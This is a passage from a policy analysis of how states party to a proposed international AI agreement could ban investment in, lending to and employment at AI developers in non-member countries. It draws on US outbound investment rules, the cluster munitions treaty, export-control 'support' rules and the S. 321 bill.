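A flat ban avoids these problems. The investor only needs to know whether the company develops AI, which is hard to hide from someone buying part of it. The ban also covers a start-up before its first large training run, when it needs money most, and a laboratory that trains only small models while researching cheaper ways to train large ones. MIRI's draft bans that kind of research, which no compute threshold would catch.

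A flat ban would cover a huge number of companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Part 850 defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions from data, and includes any tool that runs partly on one. Without the current rule's thresholds, that definition could include a firm that makes fruit-sorting machines or dental booking software. The current rule exempts companies that fine-tune another company's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. A flat ban would need a much wider exemption, because a great many ordinary businesses now sell products built on another company's model.

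The United States may accept this drawback because it wants to slow a rival's whole technology sector. The members of an AI agreement would want something narrower, and a flat ban would also remove a useful incentive. With a threshold, a developer in N can still raise money in M if it stays below the cap, but a flat ban cuts off that money whatever size of model it trains, and so gives it no reason to train a smaller one.

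A partial ban combined with a reporting rule would probably work best. M could ban investment in any company that trains above the agreement's cap, does research that the agreement forbids, or refuses to let investors verify its computing. M's investors would have to report other AI deals in advance. The ban would give developers in N a reason to open their records, and the reports would show M which small companies were growing. The members would need to review the cap at least yearly and tie their investment rules to the current figure, so that each parliament did not have to vote again whenever the cap changed.

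Members could also publish a list of barred developers. The American draft does this for other technologies. An investment that would otherwise need only a notification becomes illegal if the Pentagon has named the company, or one of its affiliates, as a Chinese military company. Investors like lists because they can check a name quickly. But a developer can form a new company faster than a committee of governments can agree to add it, so a list should only supplement the general rule.

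### When the target is any non-member

The American programme restricts investment in a short list of hostile countries, while an AI agreement would restrict it in every country that had not joined. If the United States and China joined first, as MIRI expects, the present American rules would block investment in China, which would have accepted the cap, and allow it in laboratories in India, Brazil or the Gulf states, which would not. The United States could keep its restrictions on China for military reasons, but it would need a separate rule to carry out the agreement.

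Moving to another country would do less to help a company avoid the ban. Manus caused trouble for Treasury because it left a listed country for an unlisted one. Under an AI agreement, a laboratory that left N for another non-member state would still be a barred developer if it trained above the cap. If it moved to a member state, the cap would bind it directly. M would have less need for elaborate tests of whether a laboratory is from N, though it would still have to decide where a laboratory with staff in four countries does its training.

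The legal basis would have to change as well. The American order of 2023 rested on a national emergency caused by foreign threats, and the COINS Act refers to foreign adversaries. N might be a friendly country with a small AI industry and doubts about the treaty. Calling it an adversary would be insulting and make it less likely to join. A statute that listed countries by whether they belonged to the agreement would avoid this, and N would come off the list automatically on the day it joined.

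Members would also lose some freedom to make exceptions. Part 850 allows the Treasury secretary to exempt a deal that serves the national interest. Russia's place in the October draft shows how foreign policy can conflict with such rules. Wiseman and Tang report that the proposal came only days after President Trump had waived sanctions on Russia following a deal over diesel. A government can make exceptions to its own law whenever it likes, but in an AI agreement, an exemption for a fund that one member favours would give money to a laboratory that all the members were trying to stop. Members could allow exemptions only with the consent of the others, or at least require each member to publish the ones it grants.

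### Whether the money stayed away

American investors used to matter a good deal to Chinese AI. Weinstein and Luong (2023), in *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, counted 401 deals between 2015 and 2021 that included an American investor, about 17 percent of all investment deals in Chinese AI companies. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the total. That figure includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals, so the American contribution was smaller.

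American venture investment in China fell sharply before President Biden signed his order in August 2023. PitchBook, which tracks private investment, put the total across all industries at $32.9 billion in 2021 and $9.7 billion in 2022. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and the growing difficulty of listing Chinese companies in New York probably explain much of the fall. Investors may also have guessed that restrictions were coming. Crediting the programme with the whole difference between the years before and after January 2025 would therefore overstate its effect.

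Treasury's count of notifications is the best direct evidence since then, but it is limited. The department received about 100 in the programme's first 21 months, from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individuals. That is nearly five a month, almost the same as the rate of deals in Weinstein and Luong's data. The match is a coincidence, because the notifications include chip companies and leave out banned deals, and several investors may report the same deal. The notifications do show that investors still had a legal route to some deals, which the October draft would close for AI. They don't show how many investors gave up on a deal after talking to their lawyers.

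Other funding has replaced at least some of the money that left. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, one of China's leading model developers. The Chinese state set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, in January 2025. DeepSeek's founder funded its early models through High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund. Some of the American firms' expertise also stayed in China. Sequoia Capital split off its Chinese business in 2023, and the same local partners now invest under the name HongShan.

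China is unusually hard to deprive of capital because it has huge domestic savings and a government willing to spend them. A ban would hurt a laboratory in a smaller non-member state much more, since it could not raise billions of dollars at home. It could still turn to the Gulf funds, unless their governments had joined the treaty. The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence that investment bans fail in general, but fairly good evidence that a single country's ban leaves a gap others can fill. Money is much easier to replace than an advanced chip, although it may still speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can", as Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang.

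### What a club of states would have to align

The European Union has so far only collected information. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member governments review their investors' deals outside the EU in chips, AI and quantum technology, going back to the start of 2021. It asked for progress reports by July 2025 and full reports by the end of June 2026, which it would use to consider whether Europe needed a policy. The recommendation covers every country outside the EU, so its geographic scope is closer to that of an AI agreement than the American list is. But it is not binding, and it doesn't require investors to report or abandon any deals. Rhodium Group notes that the US Treasury still worries that European drug companies may invest in Chinese biotechnology while American ones may not.

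A binding European rule would face a legal obstacle that the United States does not have, because the EU's founding treaties forbid restrictions on capital moving between member states or between them and the rest of the world. The treaties make an exception for public security, and a ban that carried out an AI agreement would have a reasonable claim to it. If one country acted alone, investors might still challenge its ban, and could move their funds to a neighbour without one. An EU-wide law would be much safer, but national governments guard their control over security policy.

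Japan and South Korea wrote their rules for other purposes. Japan's foreign exchange law requires companies to give notice before they invest abroad in a few industries, including weapons, narcotics, fishing and leather goods. Japan could add AI to that list without creating a new system. South Korea requires companies to get approval or report before they export designated core technologies. This control would not cover a Korean fund that sends only cash to a laboratory in N, because the fund exports no technology.

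Taiwan has the most relevant experience. Its people and companies have needed permission to invest in mainland China since the early 1990s, and the authorities can refuse it for sensitive industries. In 2025 Taiwan's legislature extended prior approval to investments in other countries when the sum, destination or technology is sensitive. M would also need approval in advance, and Taiwan's long use of it suggests that a trading economy can tolerate the delay. However, Taiwan designed its system mainly for factories and large companies, and it may be too slow for venture rounds, which can close in a week.

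China has also been building controls on outbound investment. Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk* describes a new regulation that includes a broad national security review and can penalize individuals. The two countries that MIRI wants as founding members would therefore both already have officials and laws to control outbound investment, although each country built them partly with the other in mind.

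These systems differ on nearly every point that a shared rule would have to settle. If M bans loans to barred developers and another member bans only share purchases, the developer will borrow from that member's banks. If one member requires notice before an investment and another allows a month afterwards, the second member's investors can move faster and get the deal. Members would also have to pool their notifications, because a laboratory that raised $40,000 from each of a thousand investors in ten countries might stay under every country's minimum for reporting.

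They would not need identical laws. According to the trade newsletter WTTL's summary, Treasury's 2024 draft of Part 850 included an exception for certain deals involving a country that Treasury judged to be dealing adequately with the same risks itself. M could likewise rely on another member's controls when investors from both countries take part in a deal, and stop doing so if the other member stopped enforcing them. Countries with large funds would have a reason to adopt real controls, since their investors would otherwise face M's checks on every joint deal. The United States can apply cruder pressure. Rhodium Group expects it to use its trade agreements to push partners into matching its investment rules.

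## Passive and indirect investment

In the invented case, the pension fund invested in the barred developer only through a venture fund, whose managers chose the shares. If those managers work in M, a ban on direct investment stops them. If they work elsewhere, M can act only against the pension fund, which may never have heard of the developer. The pension fund is a passive investor, with a financial interest but no control, board seat or access to the developer's technology. M could ban all passive investment in barred developers, but much of that investment doesn't pay for training.

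### Which routes bring in new money

A company receives money for a share only when it issues the share. If a pension fund buys a developer's existing shares on a stock exchange, the payment goes to the previous owner, and the developer has no more to spend on chips. The same is true when an investor buys an existing bond from another holder or takes over another investor's stake in a fund.

| Route | Does the developer get new money? |
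|---|---|
| Listed shares bought on an exchange | No |
| New shares bought from a listed company | Yes |
| Index fund | Usually no, unless the fund buys newly issued shares |
| Limited-partner stake in a new venture fund | Yes, once the fund buys new shares |
| Limited-partner stake bought from another investor | No, except for later payments the buyer takes on |
| Fund of funds | Depends on what the funds inside it buy |
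| Loan or new bond | Yes, though the developer must repay it |
| Convertible note | Yes when the developer issues it, no when it turns into shares |
| Derivative | No, unless the other side buys new shares to protect itself |

An index fund holds the companies in a published index, so its manager does not pick them. A limited partner supplies money to a venture fund and leaves the investment decisions to the manager. The partner usually promises a sum before the manager has chosen any companies, then pays it in stages. M's pension fund could therefore pay for a training run in N under a contract it signed years earlier.

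Derivatives are harder to classify. In a swap, a bank might agree to pay the pension fund any rise in the developer's share price, while the fund pays the bank any fall, plus a fee. None of this money reaches the developer. But the bank will normally buy shares to cover its risk, and if it buys newly issued ones, the pension fund has in effect financed the developer through the bank.

A rule on loans needs to be broad because a borrower can shift money between uses. *Countries' best practices* (2018), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes this point about arms makers. PAX knew of no loan made specifically to produce cluster munitions, but a company can use a general corporate loan for that. A developer in N could likewise borrow to build offices and spend the money this freed up on training, so M would have to ban loans to it for any purpose.

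Some purchases of existing shares also help a developer. Private companies sometimes let employees sell their shares to outside investors. The company gets no money from these sales, but its staff get cash, which makes shares a more attractive form of pay for new recruits.

### Tracing a 0.6 percent interest

Suppose the pension fund owns 5 percent of the venture fund. The venture fund owns 20 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of the developer. Multiplying along the chain gives the pension fund's interest in the developer:

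0.05 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent

Whether M's law covers that interest depends on the test it uses.

| Test | What M asks | Result for the pension fund |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Does it own more than half of the developer? | Allowed |
| Minimum value of $50,000 | Is its traced interest worth more than $50,000? | Banned if the developer is worth more than about $8.3 million |
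| Full look-through | Does it have any traced interest at all? | Banned |

A majority test suits a duty on parent companies, but it does not work for passive investment. Twenty pension funds from M could each own 5 percent of the venture fund and, through it, together own 12 percent of the developer, without any of them coming near a majority.

The minimum-value test can miss investments in the developers that most need the money. If the developer is worth $10 billion and the holding company owns nothing else, the pension fund's interest is worth $60 million, and the test covers it. If the developer is a start-up worth $5 million, the interest is worth $30,000, and the test doesn't cover it.

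A full look-through rule, which traces ownership through every fund and holding company, has no such gap. But the pension fund would need information that only others have, and a venture fund in N has no duty to answer M's questions. The rule could also affect almost everyone in M who has a pension, because broad index funds hold shares in large technology companies, many of which own stakes in AI developers. A 2025 Senate bill came close to such a rule. It would have banned direct, indirect and derivative interests in Chinese AI companies.

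None of the three tests measures how much the pension fund paid towards the training. Suppose the developer sells $1 billion of new shares and the holding company buys 60 percent of them with money raised from its own shareholders in proportion to their stakes. The pension fund contributes $6 million. If it had instead bought its stake in the venture fund from another investor a week later, it would own the same 0.6 percent but would have given the developer nothing.

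M could combine the tests by applying full look-through to new investments and exempting existing holdings. It could also avoid much of the tracing. If the venture fund were in M or another member state, that state could forbid it to buy the holding company's shares. Tracing would be needed only for funds in non-member states, and M could forbid its pension funds to invest in those unless the manager agreed by contract to avoid barred developers.

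The holding company needs a separate rule. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that the COINS Act drops the current American test, which depends on the holding company's finances. The new test is whether people or bodies in a listed country own at least half of the company or can direct it. The result therefore depends on who owns or directs the holding company, not on its stake in the developer. If M copied the act, a holding company formed in a third country, with owners and managers from third countries, could own 60 percent of a laboratory in N and still not count as a company of N.

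### What the American rules leave out

The U.S. outbound investment programme exempts several kinds of passive investment, including publicly traded securities and certain limited-partner stakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. An American may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund, or more if the fund gives certain contractual assurances about how it will use the money. The limit applies to each investor, so a hundred Americans could together put $200 million into the same fund without those assurances.

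Limited partners in American funds need no exception. Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded* explains that the American rules cover a limited partner's stake only if the fund is foreign and the investor knows the fund is likely to invest in a covered Chinese sector. The rules already bind an American fund when it buys shares. The same arrangement would work in M.

The exception for listed shares covers some purchases that give the company new money, although it seems to follow from the difference between funding a company and buying its existing shares. According to Skadden, guidance that Treasury issued in December 2025 extends the exception to new shares that a listed company sells later, if they are of the same class as those already trading, and to notes that convert only into listed shares. Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026,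 and the guidance would let American funds buy new shares from companies in that position.

An investor loses the publicly traded securities exception if it gets more than the usual protections for small shareholders, according to McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*. According to Skadden, an investor may have the right to nominate a director if every shareholder of similar size has it, but may not have the right to appoint one. Treasury had warned that investors might lose the exception because of rights that local law automatically gives larger shareholders, but the new guidance withdrew that warning.

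The October 2026 proposal would ban investment in any Chinese AI company, whatever the size of its models, but it would keep the gap for listed companies. Wiseman and Tang report that it would exclude many financial investments from the ban, including stock purchases. The ban would therefore matter much less to a developer once it was listed on a stock market.

According to Baker McKenzie, the COINS Act also exempts underwriting, including the shares that a bank holds briefly while it sells them to others. An AI agreement should not copy this exception, even though the bank seems passive because it does not want to keep the shares. Large companies usually sell new shares to the public through underwriting, so a developer in N could raise billions with the help of a bank in M.

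### The ban on Chinese military companies' shares

Another American measure covers the listed shares that the outbound programme exempts. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from buying publicly traded securities of companies that the government linked to China's military. President Biden revised the order in June 2021. Treasury now names the companies on its Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. "Non-SDN" means that a listed company is not necessarily under full sanctions.

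The order also bans derivatives and funds, including index funds, that give exposure to the shares, no matter how small a part of the fund the shares make up. Within weeks, index providers such as MSCI and FTSE Russell announced that they would drop some of the named companies, and funds that followed their indexes then had to sell those companies' shares.

This ban covers only the publicly traded securities of companies that Treasury has named. It would not stop an American from buying into a private laboratory, which the outbound programme covers. Neither measure covers shares in a publicly traded AI developer that Treasury has not named, because the outbound programme exempts those shares and the developer is not on the military list. The ban also does not apply to a subsidiary unless Treasury names it separately. M could close these gaps with a single rule for publicly traded and private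 developers.

The order bans buying and selling, but not holding. Investors had a year to sell after Treasury named a company, and those who missed the deadline may keep their shares but need permission to sell them. The COINS Act goes further and, according to Skadden, requires American investors to divest from companies on the list within a period that regulations will set. The act also directs Treasury to consider adding companies from other security lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

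A duty to sell takes no money from the company, since the buyer pays the seller. If every investor in M had to sell by the same day, buyers in N could demand a discount, and M's pensioners would bear the loss. A long deadline would reduce that loss. M could also let investors keep what they have and forbid them to buy more, which would stop new money as effectively as a duty to sell.

### A treaty that does not mention investment

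The closest treaty precedent is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008 and which came into force in August 2010. Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area the size of a football stadium, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026), by Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that works with victims, lists 112 members and 12 states that have signed but not ratified. Lithuania left in March 2025, the first country to do so, and Vanuatu's accession brought the number back up.

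Article 1 repeats the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance almost word for word and does not mention money. A bank that lends to a bomb maker is arguably assisting it, but a bank that buys the bomb maker's shares from another bank may not be.

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions still disagree about whether it bans investment in the production of these weapons. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by ICBL-CMC, the main campaign coalition, finds that at least 38 members and signatories regard such investment as banned assistance. Germany, Japan and Sweden have said that the convention does not ban it. More than three dozen members have taken no public position on this or on two other disputed points.

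A government's opinion does not create an offence, so the number of laws matters more. ICBL-CMC counts 11 members with an explicit law against such investment. None of them is among the 38, so 49 states, or about 40 percent of the 124 that have signed or joined, have rejected the investment either by law or by stated opinion. The official count in Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) is 12 laws. The difference appears to be Afghanistan, which is in the convention's list, *States Parties with specific implementation law for CCM*, but not in ICBL-CMC's. On either count, only about one member in ten has such a law.

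The laws also came slowly. Belgium passed the earliest in 2007, before the convention existed. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009) reports that campaigners launched a drive for national laws in October 2009. Members agreed in 2015 that states "may wish to consider" such laws, and in 2021 they encouraged them, but only one of the 11 laws on the coalition's list, Italy's, was passed after 2015. Senators introduced it in April 2010, and parliament passed it in December 2021, after the president had sent back an earlier version because of its penalties.

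An AI agreement that banned "assistance" without saying whether this included investment would probably have the same result, leaving the countries with the largest funds free to choose the reading that suited them. The drafters could cover investment explicitly in one line by adding "including by loan, purchase of newly issued securities or commitment to a fund", but some countries might then decline to sign.

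### How the national laws treat funds

The existing laws differ a good deal. The Belgian law, which PAX reprints, forbids anyone to finance a company involved in making or selling the weapons. Financing means credit, bank guarantees and buying the company's securities for one's own account. Violators face up to five years in prison. Investors must end existing financing as far as their contracts allow.

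Belgium's law also requires a public list of producers, companies that own more than half of a producer, and investment funds that hold securities of either. In the pension fund's chain, the list would include the developer and the holding company, which owns 60 percent of the developer. It would also include the venture fund, because it holds the holding company's shares. The pension fund could then not buy into the venture fund, even though its traced interest is only 0.6 percent. If the holding company owned 50 percent of the developer, neither it nor the venture fund would be listed. The pension fund could also avoid the ban by investing through a fund of funds, since the list does not cover funds that hold only shares in other funds.

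The Belgian government had not published the list by 2018, more than ten years after the law passed. Without it, each investor had to work out for itself which companies the law covered. Members of an AI agreement could avoid this by having a common body keep the list, so that no single ministry could delay it.

Ireland's 2008 law covers only public money under a minister's control. It bans direct and indirect investment in producers. Public investors may put money into a fund only if, after proper checks, they see no "significant probability" that the fund will invest it in such a company. If a fund they already hold invests in one, they must satisfy themselves that the fund will sell its stake or that the company will stop production, or else withdraw in an orderly way. M could apply these rules to its pension fund almost unchanged. They require investors to check a chain of foreign companies,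 but not to be certain about it.

The Belgian and Irish laws both make an exception for indexes. Belgium exempts funds whose own rules require them to follow an index, and Ireland lets public investors buy derivatives based on one. PAX thinks these exceptions weaken the laws. The manager of an index fund doesn't choose its companies, which is the usual defence of the exceptions. The people who design the index choose them, and they can drop a company quickly when the law gives index funds no exemption, as the American order on Chinese military companies shows.

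Switzerland bans direct financing, but it bans indirect financing, which includes buying shares and bonds, only when the investor is using it to get around the ban on direct financing. This spares ordinary savers, but it also means that a prosecutor has to prove what an investor intended, which would be difficult with a pension fund that invests in 3,000 companies.

### Whether financing fell

In *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, a report for PAX, Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) found 88 financial institutions with $8.7 billion invested in seven producers. A year earlier, PAX had found 166 institutions with $31 billion invested, so the reported total fell by 72 percent.

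Most of the money had probably stayed invested in the same companies. Beenes and Uiterwaal explain that the total fell largely because two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, had said they no longer made cluster munitions and so left the list. Their investors could therefore drop out of the total without selling any shares. The figures also count all investment in a company, even if cluster munitions may be a tiny part of what it makes, so they don't measure money spent on the weapons.

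The better evidence is that five companies ended production, according to ICBL-CMC partly because financial institutions had asked about it: Elbit Systems of Israel, Singapore Technologies Engineering, and the American companies Lockheed Martin, Orbital ATK and Textron. All five are based in countries outside the convention, which is where M would want such pressure to work. But when Textron announced its decision in 2016, it cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting American approval for foreign sales. ICBL-CMC also has a reason to credit its own campaign.

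Only 7 of the 88 investors had their headquarters in states that had joined the convention. Beenes and Uiterwaal take this as a visible effect of the convention, and it may be, but investors' tendency to favour companies at home could also explain it. The seven remaining producers were in Brazil, China, India and South Korea, none of which has joined. A fairer test would compare the holdings of European banks before and after their countries passed laws, but the PAX totals don't allow that comparison.

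Banks changed their policies, in some cases without any law requiring it. Beenes and Uiterwaal list 48 institutions with a complete ban on investing in producers and 62 with a partial one. Deutsche Bank and Mitsubishi UFJ have partial bans, although Germany and Japan say that the convention allows such investment. Sweden takes the same view, but five of its national pension funds have complete bans. Stigma seems to have influenced these institutions more than legal duty did.

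### Whether selling shares changes anything

The case against divestment is that every seller needs a buyer, who may care less about the danger than the seller did. If M's pension funds sold their shares in a listed developer, investors in N and elsewhere would buy them, and the developer would still have the same chips, staff and cash.

Supporters answer that the sale affects the share price. When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the others must hold more of them, and they want a discount for the extra risk. A lower share price raises the company's cost of capital, which is what it gives up to raise money. The effect depends on how many investors refuse. If those who refuse had owned a tenth of the shares, the others would each need to hold about 11 percent more, which is not much for a large listed company.

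Even a noticeable fall in a developer's share price may not stop a training run. Suppose investors value a developer at $20 billion before it raises $5 billion. The new shares make up 5/25 of the company, or 20 percent. If a boycott cuts the valuation by 5 percent, to $19 billion, the new shares make up 5/24, or about 20.8 percent. The founders own slightly less of the company but still raise the $5 billion. At half the original valuation, they would have to give up a third of the company, which might make them reconsider.

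A private developer that raises money in a few large rounds is more exposed than this suggests, because nearly all the money in a round is new funding for the company. It also can't turn to thousands of other buyers on a stock exchange. Perhaps a few dozen institutions in the world can put $1 billion into one unlisted company, and if half of them are in member states and barred from investing, the developer may not raise enough at any price. This supports a strict ban on new investment, including investment through funds, much more than it supports a duty to sell existing shares.

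Bans on buying old shares could still reduce the size of the rounds. Venture funds invest early because they expect to sell later, often when the company lists on a stock exchange. If investors in member states will be unable to buy at that point, the funds can expect a lower price and should pay less today. This applies even to funds in non-member states, which M's law does not bind, as long as they believe the ban will still be in force in five or ten years. An exception for listed shares like the American one would remove most of the effect.

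Stigma is the hardest part of the cluster munitions precedent to apply to AI. The arms makers that gave up cluster munitions had many other products, and stopping cost Lockheed Martin very little. A frontier laboratory's business is training large models. Its managers would not give that up to satisfy a pension fund, and many investors in N would see the laboratory as a source of national pride. A large technology company in N with a small AI division is a more promising target. It has other products, shareholders in many countries and a listing it wants to keep, so it could decide that a training run above the cap was not worth the questions it would raise.

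## Barring citizens from working for foreign developers

A developer in N that can't raise money in M may still be able to hire there. Under the chemical weapons model, a citizen of M who worked as a researcher would commit a crime by helping with a training run above the cap, but the model doesn't settle what counts as helping. Drafters have to decide, because the developer could use her knowledge in several ways.

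A citizen of M could take a job at a foreign developer's office in N. She could also do the same job remotely from M, in which case M could regulate her under the territorial ground even if she were a foreigner. She could advise the developer's managers for two days a month, teach at a university in N whose graduates the developer hires, write a paper with one of its employees, or publicly post code that its engineers download. If M banned only employment, employees would become consultants instead. Banning every kind of help would criminalize much of academic life, because researchers teach, publish and share code for anyone who is interested, including developers they have never heard of.

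### The American rule on "support"

The closest existing law is an American export rule that applies even when no American goods are involved. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced it in 1991 to stop Americans from helping with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. According to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), Congress later allowed the rule to cover help for foreign military intelligence services, and BIS expanded it to do so in January 2021.

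*Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives the current text. Without a licence, no US person at home or abroad may "support" the listed activities. Support includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries and "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" the activity, such as financing or negotiating. An American who keeps the accounts of an Iranian missile factory therefore needs a licence if he knows what the factory makes.

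M could copy the words "contract, service, or employment" from the American rule, which would cover consultants and remote workers as well as employees. Such broad wording does little harm in the American rule because few people work on foreign missiles unintentionally. But a large AI developer has thousands of staff, many of whom have nothing to do with training models, and the same words could make it a crime to run the company's canteen.

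Another part of the rule would help M with junior staff, who may not know how large a training run will be. BIS can notify a person individually that she needs a licence for what she is doing, and must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. M could likewise write to its researcher in N, telling her that her employer is a barred developer and giving her a deadline for leaving. The American rule also binds people who have received no notice. M could do the same for managers, but prosecute junior staff only if they ignored a letter.

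The rule is less clear about teaching and publication. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending it to foreign militaries and more intelligence services. The proposed definition of support excluded published information, material from a university's catalogue courses and the results of fundamental research. BIS described this exclusion as its longstanding policy, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include the proposal. That text has a similar exclusion for chip plants but not for missiles, so an American who lectures abroad on a subject useful for missiles still has to rely on BIS's policy.

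### What Americans at Chinese chip companies did

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security notified all US persons that they needed a licence for certain work connected with plants in China that make advanced chips. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, called this the first time that export controls on China had covered people as well as companies, although the rule on military intelligence had done so since 2021.

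The rule is narrower than the ban on working for Chinese chipmakers that many reports described. It now covers people who authorise the delivery of foreign-made equipment or materials to such plants, who carry out the delivery, or who service the items. It exempts clerical work and does not forbid employment itself. It also exempts Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, unless a Chinese company owns most of the employer. An American may therefore repair a Dutch machine in a Chinese plant for its Dutch manufacturer, but would need a licence to do the same repair for a Chinese firm. An AI agreement could use a similar exemption, since a citizen of M who works for a company in another member state is already subject to that state's cap.

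Companies acted before the exact limits were clear. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American employees to stop research immediately, and the Dutch company ASML told its US-based staff to halt all contact with Chinese customers. Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*, summarising a Financial Times story, reports that the memory chip maker YMTC asked American staff to resign, though it was unclear how many would have to leave. Fairly few people were at risk. Jeong, in *What about US export controls*, cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, while Gordon cites an estimate of hundreds that includes other professionals.

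AMEC, a Shanghai company that makes etching machines, by contrast announced that business was "operating as normal", according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*. Its founder, Gerald Yin, was a naturalised American, and it had other US citizens on its board. Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* reports that two American executives, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later left the company's list of core technical staff for "personal reasons" but stayed on as employees.

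AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed Yin as American, and the one for 2024 listed him as Chinese. The company gave no reason for the change of nationality, and Yicai Global describes the link to the American rule as industry speculation. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin planned to sell 0.046 percent of AMEC's shares to pay taxes connected with the change.

Several companies removed Americans from sensitive work within weeks, before BIS had penalised anyone, which is encouraging for M. But those companies still hoped to buy American equipment or sell to American customers. A barred developer in N would already have lost access to M's chips and money, so it would gain little by dismissing M's researcher. The AMEC case also suggests that a company can keep its most valuable people if they change their job titles or citizenship. Nobody can say how much the loss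 of American staff slowed Chinese chipmaking, because the same package of controls also cut off equipment.

### The 2025 guidance on training AI models

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies the support rule to AI. Under this guidance, an American may need a licence for any service or employment that he knows may help to train an AI model for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies only if he also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and he may not deliberately avoid finding out. BIS can also put the foreign company on its Entity List, even if nobody has broken the export rules.

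The guidance seems to be in force but little used. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Bureau of Industry and Security Policy Statement on controls that may apply*, lists it as adopted and shows no later change. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, covers the 18 months to June 2026 and does not mention the guidance. The enforcement cases in that review all concern companies, such as Applied Materials, which agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment.

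The guidance would be a poor template for an AI agreement because its condition about military or weapons use excludes most commercial work. M's researcher could help train the largest model in the world if she believed that its purpose was to answer customers' questions. An AI agreement would replace that condition with one based on the size of the training run or the type of research.

### How S. 321 defines AI research

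The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 321, contains a much broader ban. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success had driven down American technology shares. Congress has not passed the bill, which Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

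Senator Hawley's bill would forbid US persons to conduct AI research or development in China, or to do it anywhere for or with a Chinese "entity of concern". They also could not aid such work, send information about AI research directly to China, or receive it from there. The bill would bind universities and individuals as well as companies, although *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from the senator's office, describes it as a ban on American companies. It would also bind any person or company that they control, so it would bind foreign subsidiaries directly, as the Cuba rules do. The test of control comes from the rules for screening foreign investment in the United States, under which control depends on the power to decide important matters and does not require a majority of votes.

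The main problem is its broad definitions. AI includes any automated system or software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions" or to "collect data or observations". Research is any "systematic study directed toward fuller scientific knowledge". The entities of concern include every university in China and Hong Kong, whatever its field. If an American ecologist and a colleague at a Hong Kong university wrote a program that counts migrating birds in photographs, the ecologist would have broken the law, and a court could fine him up to $1 million. Emailing comments on a Chinese student's draft could be a second offence.

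Teaching is partly exempt. Training people in research methods counts as research only if it uses the same facilities as other research and is not part of ordinary instruction. A professor could probably lecture in Beijing but not supervise a doctoral student in a laboratory there. The separate ban on sending information might still cover the lecture.

Companies and universities would face fines of up to $100 million. Any offender would also lose federal licences, contracts and grants, and could get no federal financial assistance for five years. The law firm McGuireWoods says that assistance might include food aid and student loans. A conviction would count as an aggravated felony under immigration law, so a permanent resident could face deportation. The research ban carries no prison sentence. The 20-year term reported in 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download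 DeepSeek* comes from the bill's separate ban on importing and exporting AI technology. An engineer who helped build a Chinese model in China would therefore not face prison unless he also exported technology, although someone who downloaded the model in the United States could.

The same Senate bill would ban even indirect interests in Chinese AI companies. That ban also covers loans, but it applies only to companies that assist the Chinese military's use of civilian technology, help to develop surveillance or are implicated in human rights abuses. The bill's research ban has no such condition.

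Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue". An analysis in Lawfare argued that it would disrupt open-source software and be hard to enforce. The bill is broad partly because its sponsor wants to separate the two countries' AI industries, but the members of an AI agreement would have no reason to restrict harmless uses of AI such as counting birds.

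The table compares the American rule and the bill with one way that M could draft a narrower ban.

| Kind of help | US support rule | S. 321 | Narrower rule for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Covered if the person knows it may help a listed weapons or military-intelligence activity | Covered if the work is AI research or development | Covered if the work contributes to a run above the cap or to banned research |
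| Paid advice | As for employment | Covered if it aids such research | As for employment |
| Remote work | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Teaching | BIS policy exempts catalogue courses | Laboratory supervision covered; lectures uncertain | Exempt, unless a barred developer arranges it for its staff |
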